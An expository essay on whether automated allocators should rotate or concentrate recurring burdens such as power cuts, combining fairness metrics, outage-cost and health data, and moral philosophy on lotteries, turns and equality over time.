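# Rotating versus concentrated burdens in repeated automated allocation decisions

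## What a repeated burden is and how its spread is measured

Some burdens recur, and each time someone has to bear them. A utility has to cut someone off when electricity runs short, a hospital has to put someone on the night shift, and a delivery platform has to find a driver for a trip that pays badly. Software now makes or prepares many of these choices, as well as similar ones in road traffic and queues. It can rotate the burden or let it fall on the same people each time.

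Suppose a region with three districts is slightly short of power each evening. To keep demand from exceeding supply, the utility must cut power to one district for an hour, which engineers call load shedding. The utility estimates the cost of that hour at 10 units in the first district, 11 in the second and 12 in the third, and the estimates stay the same all year. A program that minimises each evening's cost picks the first district every time. After 300 evenings, the first district has lost 300 hours of power, the other two have lost none, and the total cost is 3,000 units. If the districts had taken turns, each would have lost 100 hours and the total cost would have been 3,300 units.

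The program compares the three districts' costs and picks the smallest. The burden builds up on the first district because the ranking never changes, though nobody intended to single that district out. The size of the difference matters little. With costs of 10, 10.01 and 10.02, the program would make the same 300 choices, but the saving over taking turns would shrink to 3 units. If the cheapest district varied from evening to evening, the same program would spread the cuts without anyone having asked for it.

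On real grids, the stable difference is often distance. According to *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024), a program that minimises the power lost along the lines tends to cut remote places before near ones. De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, describe the same pattern for rooftop solar, where homes far from the substation have to hold back more of their output because of the layout of the grid. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, measured how concentrated outages can become on a small test network with ten points of demand. They damaged five lines at a time, in 9,765 different combinations, and used a program to minimise the total outage. On a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (a single point bears everything), the average result was 0.86.

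They also tried the obvious fix of giving some customers extra weight in the program's objective, but this moved outages onto other customers and left the average at 0.85. The three districts show why. Multiplying the first district's cost by 1.2 raises it to 12, so the program now picks the second district on all 300 evenings.

In this example, the burden is the hour without power, and the allocator is the automated or partly automated system that decides who bears it. Each evening is a round. A district's running total is the sum of the burdens it has borne so far. Its fair share is what it would have borne if each round's burden had been split equally among those eligible for it, which comes to 100 hours after 300 evenings. Its deviation is the difference between its running total and its fair share. Rotation assigns the burden to different people in turn, by a fixed order or by past totals,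 while concentration assigns it to the same people in most or all rounds.

A lottery draws the bearer at random, and how evenly the burden is spread depends largely on when the draw takes place. If the utility draws once, on the first evening, and cuts off the loser all year, every district has the same chance beforehand, but one loses 300 hours. That equal chance is fairness *ex ante*, or before the draw. Hosseini (2024) notes in *The Fairness Fair* that how people judge it against fairness in the outcome is mostly an open question. If the utility draws again every evening, each district can expect to lose 100 hours, give or take about 8.

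### Four measures of spread

Several simple measures turn a list of totals into one number. The largest total looks only at whoever has borne most. The range is the largest total minus the smallest. The variance is the average squared deviation from the fair share. The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between every pair of totals and divides the result by the most it could be. With $n$ people and totals $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the form that Sundar and colleagues use is

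$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{(n-1)\sum_i x_i}.$$

Here are four ways of sharing out the 300 evenings, with the hours for each district at the head of the column:

| | 300, 0, 0 | 150, 150, 0 | 150, 100, 50 | 100, 100, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 3,000 | 3,150 | 3,200 | 3,300 |
| Largest total | 300 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Range | 300 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| Variance | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,667 | 0 |
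| Gini coefficient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

The largest total is the same in the two middle columns, although the third district bears no burden in one of them. The other three measures differ between the two columns. Comparing Gini figures from different papers requires some care because the formula has more than one version. The version that de Carvalho and colleagues list gives 0.67, not 1, when one of three people bears the whole burden.

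Sundar and colleagues define the price of fairness as the relative increase over the lowest possible total. For strict rotation among the three districts, shown in the top row, it is 10%. It can be much higher. In *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018), strictly rotating outages across a utility's zones cost 465,640 units, 29% more than the 360,210 for a cost-optimised schedule. In the worst of Sundar and colleagues' scenarios, a nearly equal split raised the total outage to about five times the minimum.

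Range and variance depend on the number of hours, while the Gini coefficient is a ratio, so the two kinds of measure can give different results over a long period. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over the past four semesters. If the department now splits each semester's three courses equally, the gap stays at five courses. But a score based on the gap as a share of all courses taught so far keeps improving, only because the total grows, and reaches about 0.9 out of 1 after ten more semesters.

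A worse weakness is that an allocator can improve every measure except the largest total by hurting whoever was doing well. If the utility cut off all three districts every evening, each would lose 300 hours. The range, variance and Gini coefficient would all be zero, and the cost would be 9,900. Making totals more equal by burdening some people more while helping nobody is called levelling down.

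In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) simulated ten days of high fire risk during which a utility switches off power lines that might start wildfires. A plan with no fairness term left 13.7% of demand unserved. A plan that penalised further cuts to places already hit spread the outages more evenly and left 14.7% unserved. A plan that put heavy weight on minimising the range, the gap between the highest and lowest totals, left 43.7% unserved. Kody and colleagues suspect that the solver was cutting power where nothing required it, just to raise the lowest totals. A low range or Gini coefficient is therefore of little use without the total burden.

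### Equal counts and unequal harm

The table measures the burden in hours. If it is measured in estimated cost instead, strict rotation no longer looks equal, since the three districts bear 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 units. To even out the cost, the utility would have to cut them off on 109, 100 and 91 evenings respectively. They would then bear 1,090, 1,100 and 1,092 units, and the total of 3,282 would be slightly lower than the 3,300 under rotation.

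Whether a burden is spread equally depends on the unit used to measure it, and a split that is equal in one unit can be unequal in another. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* compares equal numbers of outages with equal amounts of power shed; under the second rule, zones with high demand have fewer outages. De Carvalho and colleagues' review of grid research finds a similar divide between egalitarian rules, which hold back the same amount of solar output from every home, and proportional rules, which hold back the same fraction.

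The measured spread also depends on whether one counts districts or households. According to *Fairly Wired* (2025), most load-shedding methods work at the level of the bus, a junction in the grid that supplies many customers, and are often unfair between households. Two districts may each have 100 hours of outages, but one household in them may have a battery while another has a relative on a ventilator. Neither total hours nor average cost per district would show this difference. The hundredth hour may also do a different amount of harm than the first, depending on the harm curve, the function that gives the harm a person suffers from a given amount of burden.

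### When to check

End-of-year totals also don't show the order of events. Suppose the utility cuts off the first district on the first 100 evenings, the second on the next 100 and the third on the last 100. Each district ends with 100 hours without power, as under nightly rotation. But for most of the year the first district has lost more hours than the third, which gives it good reason to complain.

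Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, make the point with vaccines. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. Another sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Both deliver 40,000 doses to each country, but after two months of the first plan B has nothing. To separate such cases they start from a list of how each person stands after a given history, and a function that scores lists of this kind. They then define four kinds of fairness, which differ in when the checking happens:

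- Long-term fairness scores only the list at the end.
- Periodic fairness takes the lists at regular intervals, such as every month, and combines them into one score.
- Anytime fairness does the same after every round.
- Bounded fairness checks at moments that some condition picks out, for example after each further million doses.

One can combine the checks by averaging them, taking the worst moment, or adding them up. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (2026) takes roughly the last approach, minimising the "area under the envy curve". If each check measures the range of the districts' running totals, nightly rotation gives 1, 1 and 0 hours over each set of three evenings, which adds up to 200 for the year. The schedule of three long blocks gives a sum of 20,000.

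As Alamdari and colleagues point out, a single score per check does not show who is behind. Bad treatment in spring and good treatment in autumn might balance out for one person, so they add up each person's deviations over time. In the block schedule the deviations do not balance out, because the first district is above its fair share on 299 of the 300 evenings.

When the spread of burdens is checked often, exact equality is usually impossible. After the first evening, one district has lost an hour and the others have not. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) shows that rotation can leave nobody envious overall when the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people, and that otherwise no method can guarantee everyone a proportional share. Districts that are even after evening 300 are uneven again after evening 301. Anytime conditions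 therefore allow some slack, typically one item's worth, but even then they can fail. *Temporal Fair Division* (2026) cites a result that, for desirable items and three or more people with differing tastes, sometimes no sequence keeps everyone within one item of being free of envy at every step.

Running totals also don't show how evenly the turns are spaced. If the utility shuffles the order within each set of three evenings, every district still loses one hour in three, but a district may lose power two evenings in a row and then not again until five evenings later. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a separate measure for this, based on how regular the gaps between turns are.

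### Why the allocator needs a record

For some fairness conditions, meeting the condition in every round is enough to meet it overall. Igarashi and colleagues show that if nobody envies anybody in any round, nobody does overall. But a round that imposes an hour-long blackout on one district cannot meet that condition. The allocator can only choose the least unfair option each time, and those choices may all burden the same district.

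*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob repeatedly share a cake and a doughnut, one each. Alice values the cake at 0.2, Bob values it at 0.3, and both value the doughnut at 0.5. A rule that maximizes the worse-off person's value in each round always gives Alice the doughnut, because Bob gets 0.3 from the cake and Alice would get only 0.2. Bob therefore falls another 0.2 behind every round. An allocator that tracked the totals could give Alice the doughnut in three rounds out of five, and both would average 0.38 per round.

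Whether tonight's cut is fair depends on which districts lost power on earlier evenings, and tonight's costs of 10, 11 and 12 don't include that information. (Alamdari and colleagues call this kind of fairness non-Markovian, meaning that the present state alone does not determine it.) An allocator without a record has the same three costs to work with every evening, so if it follows a fixed rule, it makes the same choice every time. If it draws lots, the totals are equal on average but rarely equal in any one run. The chance that all three districts have lost power for exactly 100 hours after 300 evenings is about 0.3%, and the typical gap in hours grows as the lottery continues.

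The record can be as small as the name of the last district cut, which is all that strict rotation requires. A check on every third evening requires a counter, which Alamdari and colleagues observe is also a form of memory. Once storms or repairs take a district out of turn, a counter is not enough, and the allocator must store the running totals, or at least the differences between them.

A complete record of past burdens can make learning harder for systems that learn by trial and error. Kumar and Yeoh trained a program to share two resources per step among ten people, two of whom always stood to gain the most from them. Without memory, the program stayed unequal throughout. With full running totals, it did well in runs of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the program without memory, because the growing totals made learning harder. It kept working when older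 rounds counted for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round, a burden loses half its weight after about 69 rounds. The failure comes from the learning method, since a plain rule that cuts off whichever district has the lowest total still works when the totals are large. Discounting also means that people who carried a heavy load long ago lose their credit for it.

A full record raises a different problem when a district joins late. Suppose two districts have taken turns being cut off for 100 evenings, and each has accumulated 50 hours of cuts when a third joins the scheme. An allocator that compares raw totals would cut off the newcomer on each of the next 50 evenings. If the allocator instead compares each district's deviation from its fair share, which covers only the rounds in which that district was eligible, all three start level and each takes every third cut.

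## When spreading a burden reduces harm and when it adds to it

Suppose a utility has to impose a total of 12 hours of outages on four households. It can cut off one household for all 12 hours or each household for 3. The total hours are the same, but the total harm may differ, depending on how harm grows with the length of an outage. Let $h(x)$ be the harm a household suffers from $x$ hours without power, with $h(0) = 0$. If one household bears the whole burden of $B$ hours, the total harm is $h(B)$. If $N$ households share it equally, the total harm is $N \cdot h(B/N)$.

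If the harm from $x$ hours without power is $h(x) = x^2$, each hour adds more harm than the one before. One household without power for 12 hours suffers 144 units of harm, while four households without power for 3 hours each suffer 9 units, or 36 in total. The twelfth hour adds 23 units (144 − 121) and a household's first hour adds only 1, so moving one hour from the first household to a neighbour who has had no outage reduces total harm by 22 units.

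Jensen's inequality, a standard result about curves, makes the point general. If $h$ is convex, meaning that each further hour adds at least as much harm as the last, then for any way of dividing $B$ into shares $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h(x_i) \;\ge\; h\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i\right) = h(B/N).$$

Multiplying both sides by $N$ shows that no division does less total harm than the equal one. If each further hour instead adds less harm than the last, total harm is lowest when one household bears all the hours. If harm is proportional to hours, the total is the same however the utility divides them.

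A fixed harm from each cut can reverse the result. Suppose any cut, however short, causes a household 5 units of harm because equipment has to be restarted, and each hour adds 1 unit. Then $h(x) = 5 + x$ for any $x$ above 0. One household bearing all 12 hours suffers 17 units. Four households bearing 3 hours each suffer 8 units apiece, or 32 in total, because the fixed harm occurs four times. Concentrating the burden causes less total harm here, although the household that bears it is worse off than anyone would be under the equal split.

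Many burdens probably combine a fixed harm with harm that grows faster and faster as the hours increase. Since the total number of hours is given, the best share for each household is the one with the lowest harm per hour, $h(x)/x$. If $h(x) = 16 + x^2$, the harm per hour is $16/x + x$, which is lowest at 4 hours. For a burden of 12 hours, the total harm is 160 with one household, 96 with three, 100 with four and 204 with twelve. If the burden grows to 120 hours, the best share is still 4 hours, but the utility needs 30 households instead of three.

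### Thresholds

Some burdens cause little harm until they pass a threshold. According to the US CDC's *Discarding Food After a Power Outage*, a refrigerator that stays closed keeps food safe for up to 4 hours without power. *Refrigerated Food and Power Outages*, a US government food safety chart, gives the same limit, after which meat, eggs and leftovers should be thrown out.

If spoiled food is the only harm from a power outage, cutting power to one household for 12 hours spoils the food in one refrigerator, while cutting it to four households for 3 hours each spoils nothing. But if there are 20 hours to allocate, an equal split leaves each household without power for 5 hours and spoils the food in all four homes, while giving all 20 hours to one household spoils the food only there.

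The utility has better options than either of these. It could cut off three households for 4 hours each and the fourth for 8. That also spoils one household's food, but nobody loses power for more than 8 hours. If it could include a fifth household, each would lose 4 hours and no food would spoil, though some would if a repair crew ran a few minutes late. Dividing the hours equally does the most damage when each share is just over the limit.

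A home usually has several limits on how long it can go without power before harm occurs. Under CDC guidance, food keeps for 24 hours in a half-full freezer and 48 hours in a full one. Many batteries for medical equipment last 8 hours. Harm therefore rises in steps as an outage lengthens, and whether splitting the outage among homes reduces harm depends on which limits each home's share exceeds.

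### How measured costs change with duration

*ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) reports the newest figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which maintains a tool that US utilities use to estimate what outages cost their customers. The team surveyed customers of utilities across much of the country between December 2022 and June 2025. It asked households whether they would pay a randomly chosen price for a backup service that would spare them one outage of randomly chosen length. Businesses estimated their own losses, including the labour and materials needed to restart production. Removing inconsistent answers and protest answers left 4,156 households and 5,287 businesses, and the team fitted a smooth curve to each group.

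| Length of outage | Household, survey average | Household, fitted curve | Business, survey average | Business, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $2.26 | $1.83 | $1,001 | $548 |
| 2 hours | $7.66 | $10.91 | $3,337 | $3,571 |
| 8 hours | $31.72 | $26.62 | $7,718 | $7,708 |
| 24 hours | $54.60 | $56.66 | $13,271 | $13,878 |

On the fitted curves, the cost per hour falls as an outage gets longer, which favours concentrating outages on fewer households. A 24-hour outage costs one household about $57. Three households without power for 8 hours each would lose $80 in total, and twelve without power for 2 hours each would lose $131.

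For households, though, part of this result comes from the curve fitting. In the survey averages, one 8-hour outage costs $31.72 and four 2-hour outages cost $30.64, which is nearly the same. On the fitted curve, they cost $27 and $44. A smooth curve cannot show a jump in cost between 2 and 8 hours, and spoiled food could well cause one. An allocator that used the calculator's costs would therefore strongly favour concentrating short outages, although the survey answers give almost no reason to do so. Between 8 and 24 hours, both the survey averages and the fitted curve favour concentration.

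Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), a survey for the Texas grid operator, gives the cost per megawatt-hour of electricity not supplied. For households, this cost falls steadily from $3,964 for a one-hour outage to $1,091 for 16 hours. For medium and large businesses, it falls from $22,721 for one hour to $6,507 for 8 hours, then rises to $9,463 for 16.

If businesses each use one megawatt-hour per hour, a 16-hour outage at one business costs about $151,000. An 8-hour outage at each of two businesses costs $104,000 in total, and sixteen one-hour outages cost $364,000. Of the lengths in the survey, 8 hours gives the lowest total cost, much as 4 hours did in the example with a fixed cost. The rise in cost per hour between 8 and 16 hours should be treated with some caution, since only 1.2% of the businesses invited completed the survey.

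These curves can also shift over time. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* found that customers put a lower value on avoiding short interruptions than in a 2011 study. NERA suggests several reasons, including the spread of battery-powered devices. If batteries make short interruptions less harmful but make little difference to long ones, the case for splitting gets stronger.

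Berkeley Lab estimated losses from outages of more than a day by combining surveys with a model of the regional economy around Chicago. The estimates were $1.8 billion for one day, $3.7 billion for three days and $15.2 billion for 14 days, so the average loss per day fell from $1.8 billion to about $1.1 billion. However, these estimates are for blackouts across whole counties and include losses among people who still had power, so they are of little use in deciding which neighbourhood should lose power first.

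### Hospital admissions after long outages

Willingness to pay may miss much of the damage to health. In *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2026) studied about 23.6 million Americans aged 65 and over in 2018. They counted a day as an outage day if at least 1% of a county's electricity customers lost power for 8 hours or more. They compared each outage day with the same weekday in other weeks of that month in the same county, adjusting for temperature, rain and wind. Emergency admissions for heart and circulatory disease were 2.0% higher the day after an outage, and those for respiratory disease were 2.5% higher on the day of the outage.

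The team also looked for a minimum length below which outages did no harm, and found none. A straight line fitted the data best, with hospital admissions the next day rising by about 0.1% for each extra hour of outage. Taken at face value, this would mean splitting the hours changes who ends up in hospital but not how many people do.

The data can't support that conclusion because the study counted the hours in a day during which at least 1% of a county's customers had no power, whether or not they were the same customers each hour. A county that rotated one-hour cuts through 24 neighbourhoods would score 24 hours, and so would a county that left one neighbourhood without power all day. The straight line therefore describes counties, and an individual's harm curve could have a quite different shape.

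Outages that covered more of a county had stronger effects. When at least 5% of customers lost power, same-day respiratory admissions were 6.7% higher. McBrien and colleagues suggest this may be because the measurement is more accurate when more people are affected, and because fewer neighbours have power and can help in a large outage. If the second reason matters, cutting off many homes at once does extra harm that taking turns would avoid.

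### Repeated outages for the same household

All of these surveys cover one outage at a time. Neither Larsen and colleagues nor Brattle asked households to put a price on the tenth cut in a month. In the three-district example, every cut lasts an hour, so only one point on a curve of cost by duration is useful. To choose between 300 cuts for one district and 100 for each of three, the utility would need to know how the harm of a one-hour cut changes with the number of earlier cuts.

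The benefit of rotation depends largely on how much households recover between cuts. With $h(x) = x^2$ again, suppose the 12 hours come as four 3-hour cuts on different days. If households recover completely between cuts, each cut does 9 units of harm and the total is 36, even if the same household bears all four. If they don't recover at all, the hours add up like one 12-hour cut, and that household suffers 144 units. Rotation reduces harm in this case only to the extent that harm carries over from one round to the next.

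A household could lose power for 3 hours every night for a week, 21 hours in all, without losing any food if its refrigerator cools down again between cuts. Lost income or sleep may take longer to make up, as when someone works several night shifts in a row. Rotation helps by giving people more time to recover between burdens. If four households take turns, with one cut each evening, each has three evenings free between cuts. If recovery takes two evenings, each household recovers before its next cut, and adding a fifth household would not help recovery further.

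McBrien and colleagues found that hospital admissions for heart and circulatory disease stayed higher for three days after an outage, so the effects of daily cuts in one place could overlap. County-wide admissions are only a rough guide to how long effects can last, though, because they don't measure how long each person takes to recover.

Larsen and colleagues found that households that had lost power in the past 12 months would pay $56.85 to avoid a 24-hour outage, compared with $46.08 for other households. They suggest that people who have been through an outage may remember its costs more vividly or be less willing to put up with another. If the earlier outage caused the whole difference, two outages would cost $103 if they hit the same household and $92 if they hit two different ones. But households that lose power more often may differ in other ways. The saving from spreading outages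 would also be small over a long rotation, because soon every household would have had a recent outage.

### Adaptation and the cost of switching

A household that knows it will always be the one to lose power can prepare for outages. In Larsen and colleagues' fitted model, a 24-hour outage costs a household with a backup generator $43.21 and one without $58.28, a difference of about $15. If a generator cost $1,000, it would pay for itself after 67 such outages. A household facing 80 outages would therefore save money by buying one, but if four households faced 20 each, none of them would. Concentrating the outages lowers the total cost in this example because one generator covers all of them.

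The real benefit of a generator may be larger than $15. Gorman and Callaway (2024), in *Do notifications affect households’ willingness to pay to avoid power outages?*, found the opposite pattern in California, where owners of backup power were willing to pay more than non-owners to avoid outages. People who mind outages most are probably also the most likely to buy backup power, so comparing the two groups would understate its benefit.

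But this argument for concentration only works if people know they will keep being chosen and can afford to prepare. A program that always picks the cheapest district may not tell the people who live there. According to the earlier studies that Brattle reviewed, households in lower-income regions are less likely to have technologies such as batteries.

Switching the burden from one person to another can also add to the harm. If the utility splits one 12-hour outage among four factories, four production lines have to restart instead of one. But with nightly one-hour cuts, 300 evenings bring 300 restarts whether or not the districts take turns. Harm that comes with every cut is therefore a reason not to split up a long outage, but not a reason to pick the same district every night. Adjustments that each person makes only once, such as buying a generator or learning an awkward delivery route,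 are a reason to keep the burden in one place.

### Advance notice

With a published rota, people know when their turn will come. A burden that always falls on the same people is just as predictable once they have noticed the pattern, whereas a lottery held each evening gives almost no warning. People who have notice can charge batteries, move a work meeting or reschedule a production run.

The evidence that warning customers reduces the cost of an outage is fairly consistent for businesses but mixed for households. Larsen and colleagues described the same outage to some respondents with a warning and without one, and businesses estimated lower costs when they had a warning. Brattle found that warning lowered costs for every class of customer, but Larsen and colleagues tested it in their household model and left it out because it added little to the predictions.

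Gorman and Callaway ran a randomised test with 2,120 households in California. They asked how much people would add to their monthly bill for a year to avoid two 40-hour outages during the fire season. Each respondent read that the outages would come with no notice, one day's notice or seven days' notice. Those promised notice offered 10% to 20% less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample size was chosen to detect a difference of 15% to 20%, so the test could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The outages were also very long, and a day's warning may not help much with those. Warning could be worth relatively more before a 3-hour cut, when a charged laptop may be all a household needs.

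### Differences in vulnerability

Now suppose one of the four households suffers three times as much from any given outage, so its harm curve is $3x^2$ while the others keep $x^2$. Splitting the 12 hours equally now does 54 units of harm. Sparing the vulnerable household and giving the others 4 hours each does 48. The lowest total, 43.2, comes from giving the vulnerable household 1.2 hours and the others 3.6 each, because at that point one more minute of outage would do the same harm in every home.

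Spreading a burden can reduce harm when the danger begins only past a threshold. Someone whose breathing equipment has an 8-hour battery may get through a 3-hour power cut safely but be in mortal danger after 9 hours. Three 3-hour cuts in a row could be just as dangerous if the battery has no time to recharge between them.

It is hard to identify vulnerable people from averages. McBrien and colleagues expected outages to do more harm in counties where more older people use medical equipment at home, but for respiratory disease they found a weaker effect there. Equipment users may be better prepared, or some may die before they reach hospital. The data also do not separate ventilators from wheelchairs and beds.

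Willingness to pay is also a poor guide, because it depends on what people can afford. In Larsen and colleagues' model, a 24-hour outage costs $61.09 for a household where someone has a health condition that an outage could worsen, and $53.78 for one without. Income makes a bigger difference: the cost is $63.77 for households earning over $150,000 a year and $49.31 for those earning under $50,000. The model multiplies these effects, so the estimated cost for a low-income household with a sick member is about 12% lower than for a high-income household where everyone is well, and an allocator that minimised this cost would cut off the household with the sick member first.

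## Whether equal totals over time are enough for fairness

A schedule can do the least total harm and still leave nearly all of it with one household. In the earlier example with a fixed harm per cut, concentrating the outage minimized total harm but gave one household 17 units, while an equal split gave each household 8. The household with 17 may well ask why reducing the harm to three other homes should justify its loss.

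T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a well-known argument against adding up losses in this way. After an accident, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that the rescuers shouldn't wait for the match to end, however many people are watching. Under his theory, contractualism, people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person's objection to a principle counts separately. The viewers therefore cannot combine their objections, and no single viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to more shocks.

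Comparing objections one at a time favours the equal split, because an objection to bearing 17 units is stronger than an objection to bearing 8. It also counts against cutting off the first of the three districts on all 300 evenings, because that district would bear 3,000 units, while no district bears more than 1,200 under rotation.

Scanlon's argument is weaker when the losses are similar. If one household would lose 17 units and the only alternative would make a thousand others lose 16 each, it seems wrong to ignore how many households lose. Scanlon tentatively allowed numbers to count when the smaller loss is serious enough to be comparable to the larger one. His argument therefore rules out extreme concentration more clearly than it settles whether one district should bear 109 hours and another 91.

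### Claims, lotteries and turns

The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason for someone to have a good that is owed to that person, for example because they need or deserve it. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), Broome asked when fairness calls for a random choice, and he developed his answer in *Fairness* (1990). If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, doctors cannot divide it, but a lottery can give each patient an equal chance. Broome calls this "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to having the good.

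Broome also favours lotteries when claims are slightly unequal, with better odds for the stronger claim. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, illustrate this with two patients whose chances of surviving a transplant are 51% and 49%. Always choosing the first would leave the second with no chance because of a two-point difference. But if the chances were 99% and 1%, a lottery win for the second patient would look unfair, an objection they take from the philosopher Brad Hooker. They therefore suggest giving some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only among people near the cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that Broome finds the weighted lottery plausible but gives no argument for it, and they suggest that fairness may simply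 require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim.

Repetition lets the utility divide over many evenings what it cannot divide in one. Two of the three districts have power during the hour of shortage each evening, which makes 600 district-hours over 300 evenings. If the claims are equal, each district should get 200, and taking turns achieves this. A lottery gives each district only a chance of a share instead of an actual share, so on Broome's account it is second best whenever there are enough similar rounds to take turns. It is still useful for deciding who goes first, or who bears a leftover round or a burden that comes only once.

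Turns can also reflect unequal claims. If the districts' claims to power are in the ratio 4:3:3, the 600 hours of power divide into 240, 180 and 180, which leaves outages of 60, 120 and 120 hours. The district whose claim is one third stronger has half the outage hours of each of the others. If the utility instead divides the 300 hours of outage in inverse proportion to the claims, the districts lose about 82, 109 and 109 hours. Dividing turns in proportion to claims therefore requires deciding whether to count hours with power or hours without it.

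In a 1967 comment on John Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism, the economist Peter Diamond argued that chances have value. Suppose a society can either give a benefit to person A for certain or toss a coin between A and B, and it regards the two possible outcomes as equally good. By the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, the coin toss is exactly as good as giving the benefit to A, since it only mixes two equally good outcomes. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives B "a fair shake".

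If A wins by coin toss rather than by decree, B cannot complain that the allocator put A's interests above B's. This holds even if a lost chance is worth nothing, as one could argue, since B ends up with the same either way. Saunders (2008) argues similarly in *The equality of lotteries* that allocating school places by lottery keeps out unjust influences that would affect an auction. The public is not always persuaded, and a school lottery in Brighton and Hove, England, caused an outcry.

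A single draw for the whole year would fully meet Diamond's objection. Yet by the two-hundredth evening, the loser could point out that the utility could easily shift the burden to someone else. A new draw each evening is better, though the totals would still diverge. Diamond's argument supports a lottery over a fixed choice of victim, but not over taking turns. The case for a lottery is stronger where sharing the burden would seriously harm everyone, so that someone has to bear all of it.

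### Fairness and levelling down

People can be treated equally and still badly. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims receive perfectly fair treatment if they all get the same amount of a good, even if that amount is nothing. Weber makes the same point about equality in general in *Should Desert Replace Equality*, where he notes that two people with the same income are fully equal whether both are rich or both are poor. On Broome's view, if all three districts had equal claims, a utility that cut them all off every evening would treat them with perfect fairness. Critics of equality regard such levelling down as a decisive objection, because it is hard to see what is good about a change that helps nobody.

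Broome can answer that people also have a reason, separate from fairness, to want their claims satisfied. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) reasons the same way about a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should still save the five because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

*Inequality* (Temkin 2001) also treats equality as one ideal among several. Egalitarians in Temkin's sense think it is bad, because it is unfair, for some people to be worse off than others "through no fault or choice of their own". They can accept that levelling down removes an unfairness and still condemn it for making people worse off. Other philosophers replace equality with priority, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On that view, levelling down is not good in any respect, because it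 benefits nobody.

Both answers imply that an allocator should not impose burdens that the shortage doesn't require. The wildfire plan that left 43.7% of demand unserved probably broke this rule. Rotation among the three districts doesn't break it, even though it raises the total burden by 10%, because it spares the first district 200 hours. Calling every step towards equality that raises the total burden "levelling down" would confuse the two cases.

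### Which stretch of time counts

Whether people's totals are equal depends on the period over which they are added up. Most egalitarian philosophers use a person's whole life. According to Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, they do so partly because a person remains the same person over time, and partly because a difference at one moment may reflect earlier choices about work or saving. Turn-taking fits this view well, since whoever bears the burden now can be compensated later.

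Dennis McKerlie, who raised the problem in *Equality and time* (1989), imagined a feudal society in which two castes swap places every twenty years, so that each dominates the other for equal periods. In a later example, old people live in miserable, crowded homes while the young live in comfort, and each person experiences both conditions as they age. Both societies seem objectionable even though lifetime totals are equal, which suggests that equality over whole lives is not enough.

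McKerlie and Temkin distinguish between comparing people's complete lives, what they have at the same moment, and what they have at the same stage of life, which can give different answers. The city and the caste society are both equal over complete lives but unequal at the same moment. The city is also equal when people are compared at the same stage of life, because everyone has the same kind of old age. The caste society is not, because one generation of lords spends its youth in charge while its serfs spend theirs in subjection.

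Nightly rotation also fails the test of equality at each moment, since one district is dark while the other two have light. If the test compared whole evenings instead, the utility would have to cut off every district for 20 minutes each evening to pass. That would triple the number of cuts, which would not be worthwhile if each one causes a fixed harm. An hour in the dark also seems unlikely to be unfair in the way that serfdom is.

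Cass, following the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, attributes part of the difference to how people relate to one another. When two castes swap places, one still rules the other and somebody is always a serf, whereas a district without power for an hour is not under its neighbours' command. Taking turns is therefore easier to defend for a burden that is only unpleasant than for one that puts people under others' control or marks them as inferior. Cass adds that a relation that looks objectionable at one moment may look different over time, as when colleagues take turns chairing a meeting.

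Some goods also have a minimum level that people need at every stage of life. Cass scores a person's ability to live autonomously from 0 to 5, where 0 means even the basic conditions are missing. One person scores 2 in the first half of life and 3 in the second, while another scores 5 and then 0. Both lives total 5, but the second person's greater autonomy early on doesn't seem to make up for losing it completely later. Cass makes the same argument about a society that denies free speech only to the old.

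If a power cut outlasts the battery on someone's breathing equipment, equal totals over time do not make up for the danger, even if every household on the rota faces a cut that long in turn.

Kappel, in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, argues instead that if such cases trouble us, we should explain our concern by priority for the worse off rather than revise the idea of lifetime equality. On this view, the old people in their crowded homes have a strong case for help because their lives are going badly, whatever the young have at the time. An allocator based on this view would need data on how badly off people are now, as well as how many turns they have had.

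### Repeated exclusion by similar algorithms

A person can also bear the same burden repeatedly because many allocators decide in the same way. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe the worry that when employers share one algorithm, a job applicant it ranks badly may be rejected by all of them. Their own result concerns the employers, and shows that two firms may each do best by adopting a more accurate shared ranking, yet hire worse people on average than if both had kept their own less accurate but independent judgements.

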